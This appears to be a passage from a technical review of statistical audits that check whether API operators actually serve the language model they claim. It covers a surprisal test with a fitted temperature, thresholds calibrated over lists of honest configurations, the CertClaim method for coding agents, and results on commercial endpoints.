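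For each experiment, the researchers listed 16 to 19 honest configurations. They then tried the test on 26 commercial endpoints that they presumed honest but whose settings they did not know.

### How surprising a reply is

The verifier runs the claimed model over each reply to get the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisals. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so the test compares each token's surprisal with the average surprisal that the claimed model itself would produce at that point. At temperature T, the score of a reply is

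z(T) = (sum of surprisals − sum of expected surprisals) / √(sum of their variances).

If the claimed model wrote the reply at temperature T, the score is usually near 0. For long replies, it roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about one reply in 740 scores above 3. Another model may produce words that are very unlikely under the claimed model, which raises the score.

For example, suppose a reply has 30 tokens, and at each one the claimed model picks a common word 80% of the time and an unusual word 20% of the time. The common word has a surprisal of 0.22 and the unusual one 1.61, for an average of 0.50. A reply with six unusual words, the expected number, scores 0, and a reply with 13 scores 3.2.

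### One temperature for the whole batch

An honest operator's model also produces more unusual words at a higher temperature. To avoid wrongly flagging such an operator, the API audit fits the temperature to the replies. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the whole batch's scores sum to nearly zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3.

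A temperature change affects every reply, so one fitted temperature can undo it. A few foreign replies move the fitted temperature only a little, and many of them still stand out. The table continues the example with a substitute that picks the unusual word 40% of the time, and shows how many of 200 replies, on average, would score above 3.

| Operator | Count at a fixed temperature of 1 | Fitted temperature | Count after fitting |
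|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, temperature 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Honest, temperature 1.5 | 11.5 | 1.50 | 0.7 |
| Sends 10% of requests to the substitute | 9.0 | 1.10 | 5.9 |
| Sends 25% to the substitute | 21.5 | 1.26 | 8.8 |
| Sends every request to the substitute | 84.3 | 1.80 | 4.2 |

At a fixed temperature of 1, the honest operator running at 1.5 has a higher count than the operator who diverts a tenth of requests, so no threshold can reliably pass the honest operator and flag the other. After fitting, the honest operator's count is much lower.

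The last row shows a possible weakness. An operator who replaces the model completely also shifts the whole batch, and the fitted temperature absorbs much of that shift. Real replies differ in more ways than this example allows, but the researchers tested only diversion of up to 25%, not complete substitution. In the example, the fitted temperature reaches the top of its range, which should make the verifier suspicious.

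The test also needs replies with many tokens. If the refund agent's log contains only its decisions, an escalation with a 20% probability scores exactly 2. The count would stay at zero no matter how often the agent escalated at that temperature.

### A threshold set by the worst configuration

Some settings, such as presence and repetition penalties, do not act like temperature. These penalties make a model less likely to reuse tokens, so they matter only where it would naturally reuse them. Some honest replies therefore score above 3 even after fitting.

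The researchers generated replies locally under each listed configuration and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. Let K be the number of replies in an audit that score above 3. The threshold is

τ = the largest 95th percentile of K under any listed configuration,

and the verifier rejects the operator's claim if K exceeds τ.

This is a compact form of Berger's rule. Every configuration's test uses the same count, so a count above the largest percentile is above all of them. An honest operator who uses any one listed configuration throughout therefore has at most a 5% chance of being falsely accused, apart from simulation error. A threshold computed by pooling all the honest runs would not guarantee this.

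The configuration with the most high-scoring replies sets the threshold for every operator. With 200 requests, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8, although under a bell curve the average count would be about 0.3. An operator with ordinary settings therefore gets an allowance that only operators with unusual settings, such as a strong repetition penalty, need, and can use it to hide diverted requests.

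### Real services, simulated substitution

The claimed models were Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open models that many companies serve through OpenRouter. The researchers used two protocols. In the short one, they asked for a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens, with reasoning off. In the long one, they left the sampling settings to the operator and allowed up to 400 tokens. The prompts came from real conversations, programming and mathematics, in English and Chinese. The main study collected 143,955 replies for about $30.

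The list of honest configurations included several temperatures, several cutoffs for unlikely tokens, a default system prompt, reduced-precision weights and five penalty settings. The researchers fixed the list and the thresholds before scoring any reply from a commercial service.

They measured false accusations on 26 "plain" endpoints, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. Each endpoint advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or stated no precision, documented no added system prompt, and passed a short check that it obeyed the temperature setting.

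To measure power, the researchers mixed replies from substitute models on commercial services with replies they generated from the claimed model under the protocol's default configuration. The power figures therefore apply to an operator who runs the claimed model with standard settings. An operator with other settings could have a higher or lower count before diverting anything.

The table gives the results for 200 requests. The main substitute for Qwen was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by a third party. For Gemma, it was a mixture-of-experts model from the same family.

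| Claimed model and protocol | Threshold | Highest false-accusation rate at a plain endpoint | Power, 5% diverted | Power, 10% diverted | Power, 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Most plain endpoints did much better than the worst ones. All but three of the 26 had false-accusation rates below 1% under both protocols.

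When 10% of requests are diverted, increasing the number of requests to 400 raises power from 33% to 62% for short Qwen replies and from 69% to 93% for long ones. Models from other families are easier to detect. Even when they answer only 5% of 200 requests, power is between 54% and 96%.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes to compute on one local graphics processor. Rescoring the same replies gives exactly the same result, so an accused operator can more easily check the verifier's work.

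### Why two earlier tests detected nothing

The researchers adapted the MMD and rank tests by calibrating them on the same list of configurations and taking the largest percentile as the threshold. Both then falsely flagged the plain endpoints in at most 0.5% of audits, but neither ever detected the main substitute at 10% diversion.

The refund agent shows why comparing whole distributions is difficult here. The MMD between the claimed model and the substitute that escalates 40% of requests is 0.08. If the operator diverts only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the escalation rate rises from 20% to 22% and the MMD falls to 0.0008, because the MMD shrinks with the square of the diverted share. An honest operator at temperature 2 has an MMD of about 0.036. A test with a threshold that allows for this temperature can't detect the diversion, whose MMD is one forty-fourth as large.

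The adaptation disadvantaged the MMD test more than the rank test. The rank test kept Zhu and colleagues' design of one service reply and 100 local replies per prompt, but the MMD test used only two replies per prompt from each side instead of the usual ten. The researchers therefore ran a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt, a temperature of 1 and a list of 11 configurations. The MMD test still had zero power against two substitutes, even when they answered a quarter of the requests.

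These results concern partial substitution with few requests. When Lu and colleagues calibrated existing tests over a list, the tests became valid for most claims and detected many complete substitutions, but each test missed at least one substitute.

### What the fitted temperature adds

Without fitting, power against the main substitute at 10% diversion fell to zero in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, which used short Gemma replies, a fixed temperature of 1 worked about as well as fitting. The method of fitting also matters. The verifier could use maximum likelihood, as in the split likelihood ratio test, but this gives more weight to replies whose surprisal varies more.

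Suppose that, at some temperature, a penalty leaves short replies with surprisals 2 above expectation and an equal number of long replies 2 below. A maximum-likelihood fit would keep this temperature because the differences cancel. But if the standard deviation is 1 for the short replies and 4 for the long ones, dividing by it gives scores of 2 and −0.5. The short replies are then close enough to the cutoff of 3 that ordinary variation will push many of them over it. The API audit instead raises the temperature until the scores cancel.

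In the experiments, both methods found nearly the same temperature when the operator used default settings. They differed on configurations that temperature cannot imitate. Maximum likelihood left more high-scoring replies under repetition penalties and the default system prompt, which raised the threshold and cost power:

| Claimed model and protocol | Threshold, audit's method | Threshold, maximum likelihood | Power, audit's method | Power, maximum likelihood |
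|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 9 | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 10 | 69% | 6% |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 9 | 89% | 80% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The verifier also needs the probabilities of all tokens, but many services that report probabilities give only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Restricting the scores to those 20 reduced power for long Qwen replies from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that best distinguish a substitute's replies are often not among them.

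### The developer's own endpoint

One of the 17 plain Qwen endpoints belonged to the model's developer. When the researchers removed the five penalty settings from the list, the test flagged this endpoint in 26.9% of short-protocol audits. With the penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5%.

The likely reason is in the documentation Qwen provides with the weights, where Qwen recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 when reasoning is off, as it was in the short protocol, and no penalty when reasoning is on. A verifier who assumed that penalties were always zero would have accused the model's developer of serving it improperly.

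This is good evidence for including penalties. It is weaker evidence that a list can cover settings nobody has looked for, because the researchers knew from an earlier study that the developer's endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 and put that value on the list.

Including the penalties lowered the highest false-accusation rate for long Qwen replies from 7.4% to 0.2%, but did not noticeably change it for either Gemma protocol. A verifier can't tell which settings matter without trying them on the claimed model and the relevant type of request.

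### A substitute that almost disappears

For long Qwen replies, the test nearly always missed one substitute, the previous release served on its developer's own platform. Power was zero at 10% diversion and 7% at 25%, and doubling the requests from 200 to 400 did not help. When a third-party company served the same older model, power was 69% at 10% diversion and 98% at 25%.

The model had the same name in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how the two companies served it. In the short protocol, which fixed the temperature, the test detected the copy on the developer's platform slightly more often than the third party's (42% against 33%). The test failed only when each company used its own default settings.

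Tight cutoffs could explain this, although the researchers did not test it. For the newer model without reasoning, Qwen recommends choosing among at most 20 tokens and dropping the least likely ones that make up the last 20% of probability. If the platform used similar cutoffs with the older model, its replies would contain few surprising words. The test counts a reply against the operator only if it is too surprising.

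A dishonest operator could try to exploit this by making the substitute's replies more predictable. The experiments included no operator who adjusted the substitute to evade the test. A verifier could also count replies with unusually low scores, but would have to recalibrate the threshold, because honest operators use tight cutoffs too.

### Honest operators outside the list

The researchers set the threshold to give a false-accusation rate of 5% under each listed configuration, but accepted up to 10% at a real endpoint. The highest rate, 6.9%, came from a plain Gemma endpoint with 8-bit weights, which suggests the list did not represent that endpoint's configuration well. Random variation in the replies could also explain the rate, since all 4,000 simulated audits of an endpoint drew on the same 1,000 prompts.

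Even an acceptable failure rate per audit can make honest operators likely to fail at least once when audits are frequent. If an honest operator has a 6.9% chance of failing each monthly audit, independently of the others, it has about a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. At the 10% limit, the chance is 72%. The verifier would need a stricter threshold for each audit, or a rule that combines the evidence from all of them.

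The choice of plain endpoints also affects the result. The researchers analyzed ten other endpoints separately because each used 4-bit weights, documented an added system prompt or appeared to ignore the temperature setting. Six of them had rates above 10% under at least one protocol. For long Gemma replies, the rates at five endpoints ranged from 13% to 53%. If these operators served the claimed model and disclosed their changes, customers might reasonably consider them honest.

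Excluding one Gemma endpoint is particularly hard to justify for the long protocol. Its only known peculiarity was that it appeared to ignore the temperature setting, which that protocol left to the operator anyway. The endpoint failed 13.4% of long-protocol audits, and the test would have exceeded its 10% limit if the researchers had counted it as plain.

Nobody outside the companies confirmed that the 26 plain endpoints were honest either. Eight of them stated no precision, which is common enough that OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* has an "unknown" label. The test rarely flagged any of the 26, so if one were dishonest, the test would have missed a deviation, but the false-accusation rates would not be too low.

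The 26 results are encouraging for operators with similar, conventional settings, but they don't rule out exceptions. Even if these endpoints were a random sample, finding none above the 10% limit would only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 11% of similar endpoints exceed it.

An unusual system prompt is the clearest exception. One Qwen endpoint, whose operator documented adding its own prompt, failed 79% of short-protocol audits and 99% of long ones. The list contained a default system prompt, but evidently no prompt with effects similar to the operator's. Fitting a temperature did not help enough, because a prompt can change the subject or style of a reply as well as its predictability.

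Venice's *Introduction* to its model service states that the company adds default system prompts before the customer's own, and gives a setting that turns them off. A verifier auditing such a service can turn them off first. If an operator documents a prompt but offers no switch, the verifier can ask the operator for the text and generate honest replies with it. If the operator documents nothing, the token counts that Wang and colleagues used may reveal an added prompt, but not its contents.

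Once the verifier has the prompt, they should add it to the list for that operator only, so that it does not raise the threshold for services that never use it.

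## Coding agents tested against a list of authorized configurations

An operator can also make the list of honest configurations part of its claim. Lu and colleagues propose this for coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a developer. The operator may have good reasons to change the service's configuration while serving the same model. Their method, CertClaim, tests whether the claimed model could have produced the evidence in at least one configuration that the claim authorizes.

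### Six published tests on honest services

Lu and colleagues served Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine configurations to see how existing tests handle such changes. The configurations were the default, a reasoning preset with its own sampling settings, two presets with reasoning off, two added system prompts, two 8-bit versions, and one in which the operator inserted project notes into the model's context.

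Four of the tests were the MMD test, the rank test, LLMmap and IRIS. The other two rely on behavior that a change of configuration should hardly affect. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the claimed model answers the same way each time, even if wrongly. It flags a service whose answers differ from the recorded ones more often than the model's own answers vary. AgentProv, by Wang and colleagues, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and compares how often the model picks each one.

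The table shows how often each test flagged the honest services and a set of substitutes.

| Test | Honest audits flagged | Substitute audits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| LLMmap | 48.1% | 30.0% |
| Rank test | 70.4% | 97.5% |
| KBF | 18.6% | 52.5% |
| IRIS | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| AgentProv | 50.9% | 96.2% |

LLMmap flagged honest services more often than substitutes. IRIS, like the MMD and rank tests, rejected every audit of the services with reasoning off. Those services make up two of the nine configurations, or 22.2%, so they probably account for all the honest services that the MMD test and IRIS flagged. IRIS rejected them even though Zhang and colleagues, who built it, say they are not trying to catch changes in reasoning effort, because such changes earn a gateway nothing extra when it bills by the token.

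KBF and AgentProv did well in their designers' own experiments but worse in Lu and colleagues' experiment. KBF wrongly flagged none of Fang and colleagues' 30 honest audits, which used various role prompts, retrieved documents and temperatures up to 0.7. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, it flagged 67.5% of audits of the reasoning preset, which uses a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty. AgentProv wrongly flagged one of 15 cases with added system prompts in its designers' experiments, but half of the honest audits in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

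Some false accusations occurred without any configuration change. Across all the models in the paper, AgentProv flagged 20.0% of honest services in their default configuration, and the MMD test and LLMmap each flagged 14.6%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the claimed model varies more between sessions than these tests allow for. They had to rebuild AgentProv and the rank test from the published descriptions, so the originals might perform somewhat differently.

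*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies models by how they behave in a harness, the program that connects a coding agent's model to its tools. It collects its reference samples under fixed configurations. Lu and colleagues' version of this method wrongly flagged 51.1% of the honest Qwen3.5-27B audits, and 92.7% in the worst of their experiments. It matches a service to the model with the nearest reference, and an honest service with reasoning off can be nearer to another model's reference than to its own.

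Lu and colleagues tested their own evidence on the same audits against the default configuration alone and against all nine authorized configurations, to find out whether the evidence or the null hypothesis was at fault. In the honest Qwen3.5-27B audits, the false accusation rate was 68.6% with the default alone and 1.4% with all nine. For the paper's seven other models, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with one configuration and from 0% to 7.1% with the full list.

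As theory predicts, more data led to more false accusations when the verifier used a single reference. With only the agent's behavior while coding as the reference, the average false-accusation rate for three open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the number of tasks quadrupled. With the full list of authorized configurations, the average rate never exceeded 3.9%.

### How the test works

The claim in CertClaim has the form "this is Qwen3.5-27B in one of these nine configurations". The test then has four steps.

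1. The verifier gives the service a batch of three coding tasks through a harness that the verifier controls. The agent attempts each task twice, with one difference between the attempts. In one task, the difference is an instruction to check the work. In another, the first test run fails for a temporary reason. In the last, a visible test contradicts the specification.
2. The verifier scores each pair of attempts in several ways, such as how the agent moves between reading, editing and testing, how many calls it makes and, for open models, how probable its tokens are under the claimed weights. The verifier also sends short prompts outside the coding sessions and applies tests such as KBF and a version of the rank test to the replies.
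3. The verifier runs 4 to 16 batches of similar tasks on the claimed model in each listed configuration, and compares the audit with each configuration separately.
4. The verifier combines the evidence within each configuration and rejects the claim only if every configuration fails.

The comparison in step 3 is a permutation test. For each score, the verifier computes

D = |sum over the three kinds of task of (average audit score − average calibration score)|.

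Suppose the verifier has one audit score and four calibration scores for each of three kinds of task. If the service uses this configuration, each of the five scores for a kind of task is equally likely to have been the audit score. Choosing one score of each kind as the audit score gives 5³ = 125 combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations with a D at least as large as the observed one, so it can be as low as 1/125, or 0.008. Lu and colleagues approximate this share with 1,999 random permutations.

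Two attempts at the same task count as one observation because the task's difficulty affects both. Each permutation mixes the audit data with data from only one configuration, so the test works equally well whether the configurations behave alike or very differently.

In step 4, the verifier merges all the scores from the coding sessions into one p-value, using the same permutations. For an open model, each configuration then has three p-values, from the coding sessions, the rank test and KBF. The verifier takes the smallest and multiplies it by three to correct for choosing the smallest of three. A configuration therefore fails if any of its p-values is at most 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The verifier again follows Berger's rule by requiring every configuration to fail.

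### Why one configuration must explain everything

The verifier could instead apply Berger's rule to each kind of evidence separately and reject if any kind rules out every configuration. This test is weaker, as the table shows for an example with two configurations and two kinds of evidence. The p-values are for a service that runs a substitute.

| Configuration | Coding behavior | Token ranks |
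|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.60 |

The substitute agent codes like the claimed model with reasoning on, but its token ranks look like those of the claimed model with reasoning off. If the verifier can match each kind of evidence to a different configuration, each fits one with a p-value of 0.60, and the substitute passes. But no honest service could have reasoning on and off at once. When the verifier instead combines both kinds of evidence for each configuration, the smaller p-value is 0.001 in each configuration. Doubling it to account for the two kinds of evidence gives 0.002, so both configurations fail and the verifier rejects the claim.

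Combining by row makes every detection that the other rule would make at the same thresholds. If the token ranks alone rule out every configuration, every row contains a small enough p-value.

The result was similar for an official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B. At a requested temperature of 0.5, its token ranks almost matched those of the claimed model with reasoning off, with 13.3% in the top tenth instead of the expected 10%. At 1.0, 58.9% were in the top tenth. The rank evidence detected the 4-bit model in every audit because the same configuration had to explain the replies at both temperatures.

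In most experiments, the two rules performed about equally. The difference was largest when a substitute ran in one of the permitted configurations. In that setting, combining by row detected the 4-bit Qwen model in every audit, while the other rule detected it in 66.7% of audits. Combining by row also raised the false-accusation rate in a few cases, for example from 2.4% to 7.1% for Qwen3-Coder, a model specialized for programming.

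### What the theorem guarantees

Lu and colleagues prove that the false-accusation rate is at most α for an honest operator who uses any one listed configuration throughout the audit. This bound holds for any number of audit tasks, calibration batches and permutations, and however strongly the different kinds of evidence depend on one another.

1. In the operator's true configuration, the audit and calibration data are interchangeable. The permutation p-value is therefore at most 0.017 with a probability of at most 0.017, and the same holds for the other two p-values.
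2. The chance that at least one of the three falls that low is at most the sum of the three chances, or 5%.
3. By Berger's rule, the false-accusation rate for the whole list is then also at most 5%.

The proof's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping an honest operator's audit data with calibration data from the same configuration leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The verifier must also fix the scoring rules before collecting the calibration data.

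Small technical differences can break exchangeability. For one configuration with a temperature of 0.15, the researchers first generated many local replies per request, while the audit requested one at a time. With 1,600 prompts, the rank test then rejected honest services too often. Generating the local replies one at a time fixed the problem.

In one experiment, the test still rejected 25.0% of honest audits of Qwen3-Coder's official 8-bit version. In another, with four batches, it rejected 17.5% of those of Qwen3.5-27B with the inserted project notes. Lu and colleagues suspect that the serving software changed slightly between calibration and audit. Chance could also have contributed, because the 25.0% probably represents three of twelve audits, and the researchers tested more than a hundred combinations of configuration and experiment. An operator falsely accused in this way could fairly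 demand new calibration data.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration samples. If a verifier happens to draw an unrepresentative sample and reuses it for 100 audits, all the audits share the same error, and the verifier may accuse many honest operators who have the same configuration.

### Which substitutes it can detect

To detect a substitute reliably, at least one kind of evidence must separate it clearly from each listed configuration, though different configurations may need different evidence. If the scores follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, it is enough for one score to differ from its average in every configuration by at least

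σ × (z₁ + z₂) × √(1/(3K) + 1/(3n)).

K is the number of audit batches and n the number of calibration batches per configuration. The factor z₁ grows slowly with the number of scores, and z₂ with the number of configurations and the required power. With nine configurations, six coding scores, two other tests, eight calibration batches and 90% power, the required difference is 3.4 standard deviations for one audit batch and 1.9 for four. Adding audit batches can't reduce it below 1.1, because eight calibration batches give only a rough estimate of how the claimed model behaves.

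A longer list has little direct effect on this threshold. Ten times as many configurations would raise it from 3.4 to 3.8 standard deviations. The larger risk is that a new configuration behaves like a substitute. Lu and colleagues prove that no test with the same guarantee can detect a substitute with a probability above

α + (total variation distance between the substitute's audit data and those of the nearest listed configuration).

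In the refund example with three possible temperatures, the nearest configuration escalates 33.3% of requests and the substitute escalates 40%. A second form of the bound shows that any test with 90% power needs at least 149 actions.

### Results for eight models

The main experiments covered three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral) and five closed ones (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5). They combined these models with two harnesses and three collections of coding tasks in 18 settings, with about 37,000 task attempts in total. Each model's list had six to nine authorized configurations.

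CertClaim's false-accusation rate was between 0% and 7.1%, depending on the setting. With one batch of tasks, it detected a complete substitute in every audit in 16 settings and in 80.0% of audits in the other two, both with Devstral. Its average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six older tests averaged above 0.77.

Lu and colleagues call a test valid in a setting unless its false-accusation rate is significantly above 5%. CertClaim was valid in all 18 settings, KBF in 12, LLMmap in 11, IRIS in seven, the MMD test in one, and the rank test and AgentProv in none. This standard is lenient when there are few audits. For example, IRIS counts as valid for GPT-5.4 although it flagged five of 36 honest audits. CertClaim's highest false-accusation rate was 7.1%, or six of 84 honest audits.

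An earlier version of the method included AgentProv's evidence and rejected some honest services. The researchers investigated why, then set the rule that excludes that evidence. Testing the method on a new set of honest services would give a more independent estimate of the false-accusation rate.

For the closed models, both the reference data and the audit data came through a commercial gateway. The results show that the method can tell apart the services the gateway sold under different names, but nobody outside the gateway confirmed which model each name referred to. A verifier of a closed model normally has to use the developer's own service as the reference, so the test can detect a change made by a reseller but not one made by the developer.

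The test had the most trouble with merged models, whose weights are a weighted average of two models' weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × claimed weights + λ × other model's weights.

No method reliably detected mergers of Devstral with its predecessor when λ was 0.25 or less. The rank evidence's detection rate for these mergers stayed at or below 8.3% even when the number of prompts increased from 400 to 1,600, although the same increase raised its detection rate for a 6-bit Devstral from 8.3% to 91.7%.

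A merged model has as many weights as the original and costs about as much to run, so an operator would save little by serving one. The failure matters more to a regulator who approved a specific set of weights, because a model that codes in the same way could still behave differently outside coding. The researchers left merged models out of their experiments on the second collection of tasks, adapted from the EvalPlus benchmark, so the perfect scores there are not evidence about this weakness.

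An operator who knows the method and adapts to it can also greatly reduce the chance of detection for some substitutes.

### Why a tolerance did not work

Lu and colleagues also measured how well a verifier would do if it allowed a tolerance around the default configuration. They used only the coding sessions and chose the smallest tolerance that let every listed configuration of Qwen3.5-27B pass at least 95% of the time. This gave the approach an unfair advantage, because they chose the tolerance after seeing the honest audits.

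This tolerance detected only 26.3% of substitute audits on average. It missed every audit of three altered versions of the model: the 4-bit version, one without the training to refuse harmful requests, and one edited to keep its behavior nearly the same. The median distances of these versions from the default were 1.7 to 3.1 standardized units, while those of three honest configurations were 4.6 to 13.5. Any tolerance wide enough to accept those configurations therefore had to accept the altered versions too.

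Testing against a list of authorized configurations works better with the same coding evidence, detecting the substitute in about 67% of audits when averaged over ten substitutes. Most of the gain came from substitutes that behaved differently from every listed configuration but were no farther from the default than the honest presets. The test still missed the 4-bit version and the one edited to preserve its behavior in every audit based on coding sessions alone. Detecting those two required the extra prompts outside the coding sessions.

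Another approach uses evidence that hardly depends on the configuration. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, a classifier flagged at most 14% of honest sessions after the operator changed the temperature, the cutoff for unlikely tokens, the system prompt or the number format. But if a substitute produces the same evidence as the claimed model in some listed configuration, no valid test that relies on that evidence can detect the substitute more than 5% of the time. Calibrating over a list lets the verifier use evidence that does depend on the configuration without accusing operators whose configurations are on the list.

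Even after recalibration over the lists, no single kind of evidence was enough for every model. The MMD test, as recalibrated by Lu and colleagues, perfectly separated every substitute for the five closed models, but for Qwen3.5-27B it did worse than chance against the version without refusal training. AgentProv separated every substitute for Qwen3.5-27B, but after recalibration it still flagged 77.8% of honest audits for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

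### Settings between and outside the listed ones

The theorem covers only the listed configurations, but a setting such as temperature can take any value in a range. If every permitted temperature is within h of a listed one, Lu and colleagues show that the false-accusation rate is at most

α + h × √(N × v) / (2 × T²),

where N is the largest number of tokens the model might sample in the audit, v is the largest variance of its token scores and T is the lowest permitted temperature.

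For a coding agent, this bound is too loose to be practical. Suppose an audit contains 30,000 tokens, v is 1 and the temperature may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. To keep the false-accusation rate below 6%, the verifier would need to list more than 17,000 temperatures. The real rate may rise much more slowly, because the bound assumes that the test is as sensitive to temperature as any test could be. For an open model, the split likelihood ratio test can handle the whole range without a list if the verifier can calculate every token's probability.

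An honest operator whose configuration is far from every listed one has no protection against false accusation. With only the default configuration on the list, CertClaim's false-accusation rate was significantly above 5% in 16 of the 18 settings and reached 87.9%. A more typical omission can also be serious, as *API-TAIL* found when its list lacked the penalty settings that a model's own developer used. Lu and colleagues collected data from a few harmless configurations outside their lists, such as a temperature of 1.3, but excluded them from all the results, so the experiments do not show how often an operator who is only slightly off the list would fail the test.

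### Who writes the list

Lu and colleagues wrote their lists from public information: recommended settings in the models' documentation, the reasoning options in their APIs, common types of system prompt and official 8-bit versions. Such documentation can be unclear. For example, PhilippeEiffel points out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that two sections of the documentation for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommend different sampling settings.

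Public information also rarely includes the operator's own system prompt. Lu and colleagues wrote the two prompts on each list themselves, one generic and one that gives the model a role. An operator that uses its own prompt would therefore have to disclose it or risk a false accusation. They conclude that operators and users should agree on the list, for example in a service contract.

A long list protects the operator from false accusations and gives it more freedom to cut costs, but a customer wants the list to contain only configurations worth the price. The paper treats Qwen's official 8-bit version as honest and Qwen's official 4-bit version as a substitute, although the same developer published both. A contract could classify them differently, and the same audit would then reach a different verdict.

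On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten long waits, and told users in the product. Many users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The paper's lists for the GPT models include low and medium effort, so a service that made the same change would pass the test. Customers who had paid for high effort would need a claim that specifies high effort.

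Each added configuration also costs money. Calibrating one takes 4 to 16 batches of six coding attempts, or 24 to 96 attempts. For an open model, the rank evidence requires another 40,000 short replies per configuration, 50 to each of 400 prompts at each of two temperatures. The nine configurations of Qwen3.5-27B therefore need 216 to 864 coding attempts and 360,000 short replies before the first audit. The audit needs only six coding attempts and 800 short replies. The verifier can reuse the calibration data for other operators who make the same claim, but must collect new data when the serving software changes.

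If part of the configuration is visible, the verifier can shorten the list for a particular audit. For example, if a bill shows whether the service charged for hidden reasoning, the verifier can compare the audit only with configurations that match the bill. Lu and colleagues prove that this keeps the guarantee, as long as each configuration always produces the same visible sign.

### When the configuration changes during the audit

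If an honest operator switches between listed configurations during an audit, the guarantee no longer applies, because no single configuration may explain all the results.

Honest operators do make such changes. Besides lowering the default effort, Anthropic introduced a change on March 26 meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn instead, so two sessions on the same day could behave differently. On April 16, the company added a limit on reply length to the system prompt, then removed it four days later after finding a 3% drop on one evaluation. These changes were in Anthropic's client software, which CertClaim replaces with the verifier's harness, so the test would not have detected them. Similar changes on an operator's servers could have led to a false accusation.

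A verifier can reduce the risk by finishing the audit quickly, asking the operator to announce updates, or adding any regular mixture of configurations to the list.

Lu and colleagues' proof for audits in several rounds offers a more general solution. The verifier tests each round against the whole list, and p is the largest of the configurations' corrected p-values. One version of the rule multiplies the evidence by

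1 / (2√p)

after each round and rejects when the product reaches 20. For an honest operator, the average factor is at most one, so the product is an e-value. Two rounds with p-values of 0.01 each contribute a factor of 5, for a total of 25, and the verifier rejects. A round with a p-value of 1 halves the evidence.

Each round's p-value is valid if the operator used one listed configuration throughout that round, whatever it used before. The test therefore remains valid if the operator switches between listed configurations from one round to the next. However, the verifier has to collect separate calibration data for every round, and a switch within a round can still lead to a false accusation. Shorter rounds make such a switch less likely but multiply the calibration work.
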